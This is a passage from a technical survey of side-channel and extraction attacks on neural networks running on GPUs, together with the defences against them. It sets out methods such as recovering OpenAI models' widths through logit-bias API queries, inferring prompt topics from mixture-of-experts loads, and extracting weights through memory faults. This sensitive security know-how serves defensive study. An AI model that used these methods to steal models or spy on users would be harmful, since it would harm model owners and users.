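| EZClone's modified library | Layers and hyperparameters | PyTorch's own profiler | Inference | Ability to replace a library the program loads |
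| Energon | Family, then layers and heads of known models | Power and temperature | Inference | Telemetry for the physical card |
| MIT cluster logs | Identity | Power, temperature, utilization and memory use | Training | The operator's logs |
| TIMESLICE-SANDWICH | Identity | Length of the victim's time slices | Training | Program on the same GPU |
| TEXAS | Category, family and sometimes the model | Timing of two hardware paths | Training and inference | Program on the same GPU |

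Attackers with more access mostly learn more detail. A co-tenant with no special rights can identify the victim's model from a list of candidates, or sometimes only its category. An attacker on the memory bus or the PCIe link learns the order of the layers and some of the volumes that determine their sizes. MoSConS used an ordinary program as its spy, which seems to break the pattern, but it needs counters that NVIDIA now restricts by default. EZClone's modified library describes an unfamiliar model most fully, but the attacker must be able to change the victim's software.

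MoSConS works only while the victim is training on a shared GPU, so it can't be used against a company that trains on its own machines and rents shared GPUs only to serve the finished model. Kim and colleagues also tested their attack only on training.

### Why the weights don't show up in counters

*Cache Telepathy* (2018), an early version of Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas's attack on CPUs, works because the number of matrix multiplications a network performs and the sizes of the matrices depend on its architecture, not on the values of its weights.

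The attention-output step in RoBERTa-large performs the same number of operations and moves the same amount of data whether its weights are trained or random. Multiplying by 0.5 uses the same instruction as multiplying by −0.02. A weight's address depends on its position in the matrix, and the number of steps depends on the matrix dimensions. A counter of instructions, memory reads or cache misses should therefore give the same reading for both sets of weights, apart from noise.

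Simple implementations of RSA, a widely used encryption method, do an extra multiplication for each bit of the secret key that is 1, so their timing reveals the key. According to *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021), earlier side channels had not revealed detailed weights because a neural network's operations don't vary with its weights in this way.

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) changes a model's weights but not the sequence of kernels it runs, so an attacker who has profiled a public model can still recognise it after a company has fine-tuned it.

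Values slightly affect power, because switching a bit from 0 to 1 takes energy. But Chaudhuri and colleagues measured power only every 143 milliseconds. A GPU that performs 10 trillion operations a second completes about 1.4 trillion between two readings, so the readings could not reveal any single weight.

The leaks also disclose far less information than the weights contain. Naming one of 90 equally likely models conveys log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits. Narrowing VGG16 down to 16 possible architectures, as Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas did in 2020, conveys about 38 bits. The 2018 version of their paper started from more than 10³⁵ possibilities, which would raise the figure to at least 112 bits. Seven billion 16-bit weights contain 112 billion bits, or 14 GB.

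Even if the victim cooperated, sending 14 GB through the free-memory query would take 324 days at the 4,000 bits a second that Naghibijouybari and colleagues achieved with it.

### Accelerators that skip zeros

Hua, Zhang and Suh did learn something about weights, because some accelerators save memory traffic by not storing zeros. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so the number of writes shows how many outputs are above zero, even if the data is encrypted.

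The attacker chooses the network's inputs and looks for the threshold at which an output changes between zero and positive. When every input except *x* is zero, the output is max(0, *wx* + *b*), where *w* is a weight and *b* is the bias. Suppose the output is positive when *x* is zero and falls to zero once *x* reaches 4. Then 4*w* + *b* = 0, so the weight is −0.25 times the bias. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that the attacker finds each threshold by binary search. Each run halves the remaining range, so 16 runs narrow it to about 1/65,000 of its original width.

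This gives only the ratio of each weight to its bias, because doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. Even so, an attacker who found all the ratios in the first layer of AlexNet, which has 34,848 weights in 96 filters, would be missing only one scale factor per filter, or 96 numbers. Deeper layers should be harder to recover, since the attacker can't set their inputs directly.

*CSI Neural Network* (2018) criticizes the attack for depending on one very specific operation and on a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit that the researchers added to take the measurements. Reliance on that operation is also why the method doesn't carry over to ordinary GPU kernels, which write zeros to memory like any other number. Since the A100, NVIDIA's data-center cards can skip zero weights, but only in a fixed pattern of two in every four, so the amount of work still doesn't depend on the values.

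### Electromagnetic measurement

An attacker with an antenna close to the chip can measure the small effect that data values have on its power use. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this method in *BarraCUDA* to recover weights from a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for embedded devices. Their oscilloscope took 10 billion samples a second, about 11 per GPU clock cycle and a million times as many as Nsight Systems takes by default.

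The attack tests every possible value of a weight. For each value, the attacker calculates the result that the GPU would get from each known input, and counts the 1s in its binary form. More 1s, or more bits that change from one result to the next, should mean a stronger signal. The attacker keeps the value whose predicted signals best match the recordings. A 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 possible values, so trying them all is easy, but it is hard to separate the signal from the noise of many threads running at once.

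Horváth and colleagues needed 15 million recordings, which took ten days to collect and process. Their network had two convolution layers with one five-weight filter each, so with the two biases it contained 12 learned numbers, or 192 bits. The effort might not grow in proportion to the size of the network. The researchers expect one set of recordings to serve several input channels, because the GPU processes them in parallel, but they don't test that on a large network in this version of the paper.

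A profiler can't replace the antenna in this attack, but it could help an attacker prepare by revealing the architecture, which the attacker must already know for the method to work. NVIDIA rated the finding low severity and advised customers to prevent physical access.

### Reading the weights out of memory

Other attacks obtain the stored weights directly. Anwar and colleagues cite one, Hermes, that recovered a complete model by recording unencrypted traffic on the PCIe link. Rakin and colleagues don't count this as a side channel, because the attacker reads the data itself and encryption would stop it.

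Other attacks exploit a physical weakness of memory chips, in which heavy use of one part can disturb the bits stored nearby. In *DeepSteal*, an ordinary program used this weakness to infer some of the bits in another program's weights, stored in the computer's main memory. Rakin and colleagues note that even a very successful attack leaves many bits missing. An 8-bit version of VGG-11 has 1,056 million bits, so an attacker with 90% of them would still lack about 106 million.

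Rakin and colleagues filled the gaps by training a substitute model that had to agree with the known bits, using no more than a tenth of the training data. For residual networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the substitutes were more than 90% accurate. Adversarial examples made with the substitutes cut the victim's accuracy to 1–2%, about as low as an attacker with all the weights could push it. Here, too, the attacker had to know the architecture first, an assumption the researchers justify by citing earlier side-channel attacks.

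*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of weakness in a GPU's memory to let an ordinary CUDA program read and change other programs' GPU memory. The researchers report that they leaked a language model's weights this way. This is far more serious than anything a counter reveals, because the attacker reads the weights directly instead of inferring them.

The attack works under narrower conditions than most of the side channels. Lin and colleagues used an RTX A6000 with error correction switched off, which they found was the default at two cloud providers. They didn't target MIG or virtual GPUs, which mostly run on server cards with a different type of memory, where nobody had yet demonstrated the weakness. NVIDIA's restriction on counters doesn't affect this attack because the program doesn't read them.

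### What an architecture is worth

Knowing the architecture helps an attacker build substitute models for generating adversarial examples, although in the DeepSniffer test much of the gain came from knowing only the model family.

Knowing the architecture can also help an attacker recover the weights. *BarraCUDA* and *DeepSteal* both start from a known architecture, so hiding it makes such attacks harder. The benefit is modest for most companies, because the attacker also needs either memory with the right defect or an antenna next to the chip.

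Competitors would be interested in a model's architecture too. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that OpenAI and Google withheld the architectures of GPT-4 and PaLM-2. OpenAI cited competition and safety. It also asked the researchers not to publish the width of its GPT-3.5 Turbo models, so it evidently considered even one hyperparameter sensitive.

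A rival who knows a model's width and depth can estimate its size. A standard transformer layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² weights, with 4*d*² in the attention part and 8*d*² in the feed-forward part. The large RoBERTa has 24 layers of width 1,024, which account for about 302 million of its 355 million weights. Most of the rest are in the table that turns tokens into vectors. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so the rival can also estimate what the model costs to run.

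A model's design also affects its accuracy. When Hua, Zhang and Suh trained the 24 structures that fitted AlexNet's memory traffic, accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%. A leak could therefore hurt a company that has found an unusually good design. But a rival can also choose from many good published designs, and would still need the training data and computing power, which Anwar and colleagues say cost millions of dollars for a trained model.

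Anwar and colleagues also argue that attackers have less need to extract weights now that most companies fine-tune public models. The argument is a good one, because an attacker who identifies the public model behind a fine-tuned version can download its weights. The architecture is already public in this case, but the attacker can use the 6.5 bits that identify it to work out which weights to download. Only the changes from fine-tuning remain private. If the company changed only the last layer, the attacker may be able to extract that too, since Carlini and colleagues cite an earlier attack that extracted a private last layer from a model built on a public base.

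The same information is much less useful when the weights are private. Learning the number of layers and width of a rival's language model would help a competitor estimate its cost, but the rival's advantage probably lies mostly in its data, training methods and computing budget. If the design is really new, most of the GPU attacks above can't recover it.

### Learning a model's width through its public API

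An attacker may not need to share a GPU. Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact width of five OpenAI models by querying the company's API.

The last layer of a language model turns an internal vector, whose length is the model's width, into one score for every token in the vocabulary. In a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, every list of 32,000 scores is a combination of the same 4,096 columns of weights. If an attacker collects the scores for more than 4,096 random prompts, each additional list is a combination of earlier ones, so counting the independent lists gives the width. In a test on Pythia-1.4B, a public model, the count stopped growing at 2,048, the correct width.

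The API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But customers could add a bias to any token's score, which let the researchers bring other tokens into the top five and work out their scores too.

The scores also reveal the last layer's weights, except for an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix that mixes the columns. Two of the costs below are for extractions the researchers carried out, and the other three are estimates.

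| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12, estimated |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000, estimated |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000, estimated |

Unlike counters, queries can reveal weights, because the model's answers depend on their values. The query attack worked on models in commercial use, which none of the GPU experiments targeted, and OpenAI confirmed all five widths it recovered. The number of GPUs the model runs on doesn't affect the attack.

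However, the attack does not reveal the model's depth or number of attention heads. In the example with a width of 4,096, the last layer has 131 million weights, less than 2% of a 7-billion-weight model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers. GPU side channels could in principle reveal the rest of the architecture. Carlini and colleagues write that a program on the same server as a language model can recover the sizes of all its hidden layers, but they cite MoSConS, an attack whose known victims were image networks.

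After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities would not have been enough, because the best method without them is still feasible, at 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. Removing the bias option would stop every version in the paper, though the researchers warn that other settings might leak the scores too. A provider can also add fake dimensions to the last layer, which the researchers used to make a 768-wide GPT-2 look 1,024 wide.

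Carlini and colleagues leave open whether their attack is more dangerous than distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the victim model's answers. Distillation needs neither the weights nor the architecture, so an architecture leak is less valuable to an attacker who only wants a model that behaves similarly.

### What counters can disclose about users

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so the GPU does the same work for any two prompts of equal length. Counters can therefore reveal a prompt's length but hardly anything about its content, for the same reason that they don't reveal the weights.

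Mixture-of-experts models replace the feed-forward part of most layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 experts in each such layer and uses six per token. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *MoEcho* that the number of tokens each expert receives depends on the subject of the prompt. Loads differed significantly for 353 of the model's 1,664 experts between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, but for only 85 between prompts about liver cancer and prompts about colon cancer.

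An expert's load is easy to measure on a GPU because the model runs one activation kernel for each expert, and the kernel uses more threads when the expert has more tokens. Ding and colleagues recorded the thread counts with Nsight and found that they correlated with the true loads at 0.993. They then trained a classifier to infer from the loads which of 116 illnesses a prompt mentioned. A random guess would be right 0.9% of the time. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on loads that software recorded directly.

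| Type of prompt | DeepSeek-V2 Lite (64 experts) | Qwen1.5-MoE (60 experts) | TinyMixtral (4 experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, same template as in training | 99.9% | 100% | 47.3% |
| Different template | 95.4% | 96.8% | 16.6% |
| Short free text | 56.5% | 74.4% | 9.5% |

Using the GPU measurements instead lowered the first figure only to 99.8%. The last row is more realistic, because real users write free text more often than they fill in a known template, and the classifier still did far better than chance there. But a language model wrote the free-text prompts from synthetic health records, and real messages would probably vary more.

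It's less clear who could take these measurements. Ding and colleagues describe the attacker as a malicious program or another cloud tenant, and write that Nsight doesn't need root access and shows which program launched each kernel. But by default, an ordinary user can trace only their own programs. The more likely observers are engineers who profile a live service and anyone who receives their traces. Those traces could reveal what a user asked about, even though they contain no text.

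The experiments also measured one prompt at a time. A busy service usually combines several users' prompts in a batch, so each expert's thread count covers all of them together. Ding and colleagues tested interference from other programs, which they could separate by label, but labels don't separate users within a batch.

Sparse attention creates a similar leak, and an attacker can observe it without a profiler. A model with sparse attention saves time on long texts by reading only the earlier tokens that seem most relevant, so the memory it reads depends on what the user asked. In *SPARLEAK*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) detected these reads with a spy program on the same GPU. The program timed its own memory accesses to determine which parts of the cache and of the address translation tables the victim had used.

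Chen and colleagues tested three language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, each with three kinds of sparse attention. On average, they inferred properties of the prompt correctly 90.9% of the time and recovered 87.3% of the tokens in the answers. They picked the correct illness out of 60 in 80.5% to 98.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for random guessing. The kinds of sparse attention that chose relevant tokens best also leaked the most.

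These results depend on conditions that favour the attacker. The service puts the same publicly known instructions before every user's question and keeps them in the same place in memory, so the attacker can work out in advance which addresses to watch. The attacker also picks each answer token from a list prepared for the task, which is easier than picking from the whole vocabulary. Knowing the model's weights and settings mattered less. Accuracy fell by at most about 1.5 percentage points when the attacker prepared by sending their own questions to the service instead.

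Chen and colleagues used Nsight only as one way to detect when the model starts writing its answer, which the spy can also detect from its own timings. Blocking access to the counters would therefore do little against this attack. Randomly replacing some of the model's chosen tokens helped more but damaged the answers. With 30% replaced, the attack's success on LLaMA3-8B fell from 90% to 73%, while ROUGE, which measures how closely an answer matches a reference text, fell from 0.48 to 0.16.

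## Isolation, confidential computing and added noise as defences

Some attackers can work with only a timer, without performance counters, so other defences keep attackers off the victim's hardware, encrypt the traffic between chips or disguise the computation.

### A whole GPU for each tenant

A provider that never puts two customers on one GPU stops the 2018 attack, MoSConS, TIMESLICE-SANDWICH and TEXAS, all of which shared a card with the victim. A spy on its own card has no time slices to measure and no neighbour competing for its caches. This follows from how the attacks work, so it hardly needs testing. Isolation does not stop operators who log telemetry, customers who profile a program in their possession, or anyone with a probe on the wires.

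The cost of giving each customer a whole GPU depends on the size of the jobs. A language model that fills eight GPUs needs them anyway, but a small job can leave most of a card idle. An A100 that could be split into seven MIG partitions would serve only one customer. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues) puts the usual number of virtual-desktop users on one GPU at 10 to 30. Providers therefore have the strongest reason to share cards among customers with small models.

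Separate GPUs in one server can still share the host's main memory. Song and colleagues estimated the length of a model's answers with a spy that timed its own reads from that memory. The reads slowed down when a victim on another GPU wrote to the memory steadily. Placing the spy and the victim on different memory controllers almost removed the signal. On a two-socket server, a victim on the same controller lengthened the spy's reads by 336 nanoseconds, from a baseline of 845, while a victim on the other controller lengthened them by 0.3 nanoseconds. This method could separate the customers on that server's six GPUs into only two groups.

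The links between GPUs reveal more about the model. In *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025), a spy on one GPU shared an NVLink connection with the victim's GPUs. By timing its own transfers, it identified which of 18 programs was running, ten of them neural networks in training. The F1 score was 96.8% when the victim used two V100s and 73.4% with eight, compared with about 6% for guessing. The spy chose only from those 18 programs, and the researchers left layer hyperparameters for future work. They tested only P100 and V100 cards, not the switches that connect GPUs in newer servers.

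Adding NVLink's performance counters raised the two scores to 97.8% and 85.4%. Some of these counters include other users' traffic, so even a tenant with a whole GPU can sometimes use them to learn about a neighbour. A customer who controls their own virtual machine can install an old driver that leaves the counters open. Zhang and colleagues used the counters to observe one virtual machine from another, but they had set up both machines inside a single rented server, and the victim was rendering 3D characters, not running a neural network. Limiting how often the spy could read the counters helped only partly, since F1 stayed above 40% with 50 characters to choose from even at one reading a second.

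### MIG partitions

*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) confirmed that a program in one MIG partition can't evict another partition's data from the L2 cache, but found a weaker effect that crosses the boundary.

The leak between MIG partitions comes from memory barriers, which make the GPU complete some memory operations before others. On Hopper cards, launching a kernel triggers barriers that slightly delay one kind of load instruction in another partition. A spy that repeatedly times this instruction can track how often the victim launches kernels. Researchers first noticed the effect in a profiler, which counted extra L2 requests when a program in another partition was active. This contradicts NVIDIA's statement that other MIG instances don't influence the metrics of the instance being measured.

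The victim ran one of 20 language models, including Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-Neo 1.3B, on an H100. The spy recorded 300 three-second traces of each model with varying prompts, and a classifier identified the model with an average F1 of 94.3%, compared with 5% for guessing. An ordinary user can therefore identify a neural network across MIG partitions without performance counters, if the model is one of those the user has already recorded.

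The traces are probably too coarse for reconstruction. GPT-Neo launched about 19,000 kernels in one inference, and the researchers reduced each trace to 3,000 points. If the inference fitted within one trace, each point covered at least six kernels on average. However, for answers of 30 to 100 GPT-Neo tokens, the spy counted the tokens exactly 97.4% of the time.

These results come from a quiet card on which the victim handled one prompt at a time. Gu, Levine and colleagues argue that single prompts are common on MIG because it suits light workloads. They tested interference only with two cooperating programs that sent each other messages through the barriers. One or two busy neighbours cut the capacity of this channel from 1.57 kilobits a second to between 0.77 and 1.30. The channel still worked, but the test didn't measure how many models the classifier would misidentify on a busy card.

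The H200 behaved like the H100. On the older A100 and A30, launching a kernel doesn't trigger the barriers, so the spy couldn't identify models this way. Changing the driver or CUDA version made no difference on any of the cards.

Miao and colleagues found that the GPU divides PCIe bandwidth among partitions as needed, so one partition's transfers can slow another's. This slowdown reveals little about a model that fits in GPU memory and only runs inference, because little data crosses the PCIe link.

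*PAGE404* (2026) describes another leak on the GH200, which combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU and moves memory pages between them in hardware. Delays in these moves let a spy in a separate MIG partition distinguish CUDA and language-model workloads with around 90% accuracy or better. The spy also estimated how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6.

### Virtual GPUs

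Virtual GPUs that use time slicing have a different weakness. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, NDSS, February 2026) describes an attack that uses what one virtual machine leaves behind in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) for the next. The TLB is a cache of recent translations from a program's memory addresses to physical ones.

The spy applied Prime+Probe to the TLB, checking after each of the victim's turns which entries the victim had replaced. On an A10, a card that several cloud providers rent out in this way, the spy monitored all 256 sets of the last-level TLB. In 91% of cases, it identified which of 100 websites a user in another virtual machine had opened. It also detected hidden opponents in the game Counter-Strike 2.

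Jin and colleagues didn't try to identify a neural network with their attack. It would help that a model reads the same weights on every run and that, as the researchers found, a program on a virtual GPU uses the same virtual addresses each time. But each turn on the GPU lasts milliseconds, long enough for many layers to run, so the TLB would mostly show which pages the victim used, not the order in which it used them. Recognising a known model therefore seems more plausible than recovering its layers.

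An earlier attack, from 2023, used the TLB to cross MIG partitions on Ampere cards. Jin and colleagues say it identified six machine-learning frameworks, while Gu, Levine and colleagues say it identified convolutional networks as they loaded. NVIDIA says Hopper closes that leak.

NVIDIA decided that the leak between virtual GPUs was not a bug, but said that newer architectures would isolate the TLB better. NVIDIA could stop the attack on existing cards by clearing the TLB after every turn on the GPU. Each program would then have to look up its addresses again, and Jin and colleagues doubt that production systems could accept the slowdown, though they didn't measure it.

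Virtual GPU scheduling may also leak information. By default, virtual GPUs compete for free GPU time, so one tenant's wait can depend on another's work. An administrator can instead give each virtual GPU a fixed share of the time, similar to the equal slices that Kim and colleagues proposed. This should weaken the timing signal but leave some capacity idle, though that is inferred from the scheduling rules, not measured.

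### What confidential computing encrypts

In confidential computing, an AMD or Intel processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host can't read it. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can extend this protection to computations on the GPU.

According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU encrypts all the data it exchanges with the CPU. The data normally pass through bounce buffers, areas of memory that the host can read but that contain only encrypted data. With a compatible CPU, a Blackwell GPU can encrypt the PCIe link directly instead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) adds that kernel launch commands also travel through an encrypted channel.

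In Hopper's multi-GPU mode, one customer gets all eight GPUs in a server, and NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts this traffic. The weights remain unencrypted in GPU memory, where access rules protect them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that someone who got around those rules by probing the hardware could read the weights. NVIDIA says the mode is not meant to prevent sophisticated physical attacks.

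The full mode, CC-On, also disables the GPU's performance counters, which NVIDIA says is meant to prevent their use in side-channel attacks. The driver setting still lets administrators use them. A server's separate management chip can normally read the GPU's temperature and counters, but in confidential mode it gets only what Nertney and Mandakolathur call an anonymous, health-only level of detail. They don't list the remaining readings, which might still include power or temperature.

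A development mode, CC-DevTools, keeps the encryption but reopens the counters so that developers can profile their code. A customer therefore can't infer from the encryption that the counters are closed. Because the host can change the GPU's configuration, the customer should check which mode is active before loading a private model. Some configurations don't support profiling at all. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list tools such as Nsight as unsupported in Protected PCIe, the eight-GPU mode on Hopper.

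### What the host can still measure

Encryption hides the content of a transfer but not when it happens or roughly how large it is. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), a security study of the H100, says only that encrypting the buses makes attacks such as DeepSniffer "more challenging". DeepSniffer needed to know when each kernel started and finished, and encrypted messages over PCIe might still reveal some of that. It also needed the traffic to GPU memory, which is hard to tap on cards like the H100.

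The host could probably learn the model's overall size. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a transfer of about 8.4 GiB from the GPU took 17,505 decryption calls, or about 517 KB per call, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. If weights travel to the GPU in similar pieces, a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights would need about 27,000 pieces. By counting them, the host could distinguish this model from one with 8 billion weights, but could not learn how many layers either has.

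Unified memory might reveal more. In confidential mode, the driver still moves pages when a kernel needs them, but encrypts them first. UMProbe relied on page-fault delays and the amount of data moved, and encryption conceals neither completely. The card's power consumption also still depends on its work, so a current probe like the one Gargiulo and Kulp attached to an H200 should still help distinguish training from inference. All of these are inferences from the design, not tested attacks on confidential mode.

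Confidential computing mode protects against other tenants mainly by assigning whole GPUs to one virtual machine. NVIDIA also officially lists a configuration that combines it with MIG, but had not released the driver for it when Gu, Levine and colleagues wrote *Behind Bars*. If barriers also cross partitions in that configuration, that would undermine NVIDIA's claim that confidential computing mitigates cache attacks.

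*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on servers with B300 GPUs, each confidential tenant receives part of a shared network of NVLink switches, which host software configures. Encryption protects the data tenants send, but NVBleed's timing attack needed only contention on a link, so defending against such an attack depends more on whether the partitions prevent contention than on how strong the encryption is.

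Reports of the slowdown from confidential computing vary widely. NVIDIA measured minimal overhead for a large language model on the B300 during steady inference. Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential computing, found that on Blackwell the time between tokens grew by about 1% with serving software adapted to the mode. With unadapted software, it grew by about 30% when arithmetic was the bottleneck and by more than 100% when there were few simultaneous requests. Training throughput fell by 18% to 32%. The victims of MoSConS and TIMESLICE-SANDWICH were both training, so confidential computing would have slowed them considerably, while giving each a whole GPU would have blocked those attacks without encryption.

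### Disguising the computation

The owner can also change the work a model does without changing its answers, for example by altering its layers. The owner of the large RoBERTa could add 1,024 neurons to the 4,096 in each feed-forward part and set the new neurons' outgoing weights to zero. These neurons contribute nothing to the output, but the GPU still multiplies the larger matrices, so a spy would infer a width of 5,120. For a text of 512 tokens, each layer would need about 15% more operations. Adding a layer that copies its input unchanged would make the model look deeper.

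Some padding adds no running time because the GPU computes whole tiles anyway. Such padding hides nothing from a spy who measures only time, though it does change the memory traffic.

Random scheduling changes the order of kernels that don't depend on each other. The query, key and value multiplications of a transformer layer can run in any order, but the next layer can't start without their results. In a network that forms a simple chain, almost no kernels can be reordered. Reordering also wouldn't affect InferNet, which doesn't use the order of kernels, or Energon, which can't distinguish individual kernels.

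Dummy kernels can hide the order of layers, but they do less to stop an attacker from identifying the model if the owner always adds the same ones. The altered model then has a stable fingerprint, which an attacker who can reproduce the changes can add to the candidate set. If the owner varies the dummy kernels, an attacker can train a classifier on many variants to find the features that stay the same. A test against an attacker trained only on unaltered models is therefore weak evidence of how well dummy kernels work.

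Song and colleagues did retrain the attacker when they tested a defence against their host-memory leak. The victim's transfers used either a small or a large area of memory, and the defence padded the small area to look like the large one. The table gives the retrained attacker's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two cases.

| Padding | Balanced accuracy after retraining |
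|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| 64 MiB | 70% |
| 256 MiB | 47% |

The last figure is no better than guessing. It required the victim to keep using 256 MiB of memory, and the researchers didn't measure how much this would slow a real service. Equal areas alone were not enough, because the spy could still detect differences in bandwidth.

The spy had only two cases to separate, so this is weak evidence that an architecture can be hidden. Making several models indistinguishable would mean padding all of them to match the largest. An AlexNet padded to fully imitate VGG-16 would need about 20 times as much computation. Hiding the difference between similar models, such as two sizes of ResNet, would require much less extra computation.

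Gu, Levine and colleagues suggest countering the leak between MIG partitions by renting a second partition that issues barriers at random, or by merging many short kernels into a few long ones. They tested neither defence. The first means paying for hardware that does no useful work, and a spy might learn to recognise models despite the random barriers. The second takes a lot of engineering, especially for programs that rely on closed libraries such as cuDNN.

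CloakLM disguises where a model's weights are stored by shuffling them within and between layers and scattering them across the GPU's memory. It also limits traffic on the PCIe link. Jain and colleagues designed it to stop an attacker who copies raw memory or taps the link from reassembling the model, and they report near-native speed with LLaMA and Qwen models. CloakLM does not change any kernels, so it should do little against an attacker who reads kernel names, counts or durations.

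### Defenders who need the same signals

Defenders can also use performance counters to detect tampering with a model. Almusaddar and colleagues' ShadowScope records the counters during a trusted run of each kernel and compares later runs with it. In one of the attacks they tested, an intruder makes the GPU skip some of a network's layers, which can reduce its predictions to random guesses. ShadowScope detected this attack in 95% of cases on average across four image networks, with false alarms in 2% of normal runs.

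Blocking access to the counters also prevents this check. Confidential computing's full mode rules out the software version, while the driver setting lets an administrator make an exception for the monitored program. Disguises interfere too, because a dummy kernel looks like tampering unless the monitor is set up to expect it. Even harmless background work makes matching harder. When a simple vector-addition program ran beside AlexNet, the similarity between AlexNet's trace and the reference fell from 0.98 to 0.90, and the researchers warn that such a drop may cause more false alarms.

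ShadowScope can also make a model's architecture easier to infer. It marks the start and end of each kernel with a burst of distinctive operations, which can encode details such as the input size. These markers help the monitor align its traces, but they would also reveal the kernel boundaries to anyone else with access to the readings.

Almusaddar and colleagues propose a hardware version that compares counter readings inside the GPU and reports suspicious kernels to the driver, with an average slowdown of 4.6%. This would largely resolve the conflict between monitoring a model's integrity and hiding its activity, because software would no longer need to read the counters during normal use. But it needs a new chip design, so operators of existing cards still have to choose between the two.

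### Defences and the signals they leave

In the table, "tested" refers to an experiment on the defence or on an attack that got past it, and "inferred" means that the conclusion follows from how the defence works.

| Defence | Signals it removes or weakens | Signals that remain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters for administrators only | Ordinary users' counter readings | Timing, telemetry and traces of one's own programs | Tested: timing attacks succeed without counters |
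| Slower or rounded readings | Fine changes in memory use or counters | Totals and slow changes | Tested on websites and 3D characters; inferred for architectures |
| Whole GPU per tenant | Contention and time slicing within the GPU | Host memory, links between GPUs and operators' logs | Protection inferred; leaks between GPUs tested |
| Separate memory controllers | Contention for host memory | Links between GPUs and operators' logs | Tested for host memory; the rest inferred |
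| MIG | Contention for SMs, cache space and GPU memory | Memory barriers, PCIe traffic and power of the whole card | Tested: a spy identified 20 language models on an H100; power inferred |
| Virtual GPUs | Power and temperature readings inside the virtual machine | TLB contents and perhaps time slices | TLB leak tested on websites and a game; inferred for neural networks |
| Confidential computing, full mode | Counters and the content of CPU–GPU traffic | Timing and volume of transfers, and external power measurements | Counter block documented by NVIDIA; remaining signals inferred |
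| Padding of host-memory use | Differences in the area of memory used | Differences in bandwidth | Tested with two cases and a retrained attacker |
| Dummy kernels and altered layers | Layer order and dimensions | Stable patterns that a retrained classifier can learn | Inferred |
| Random scheduling | Order of independent kernels | Kernel counts, total time and average power | Inferred |
| Extra barriers or merged kernels | Kernel-launch patterns across MIG partitions | PCIe traffic and power of the whole card | Inferred |
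| CloakLM | Layout of weights in memory and on the PCIe link | Kernel names, counts and durations | Tested against memory copies and PCIe taps; remaining signals inferred |
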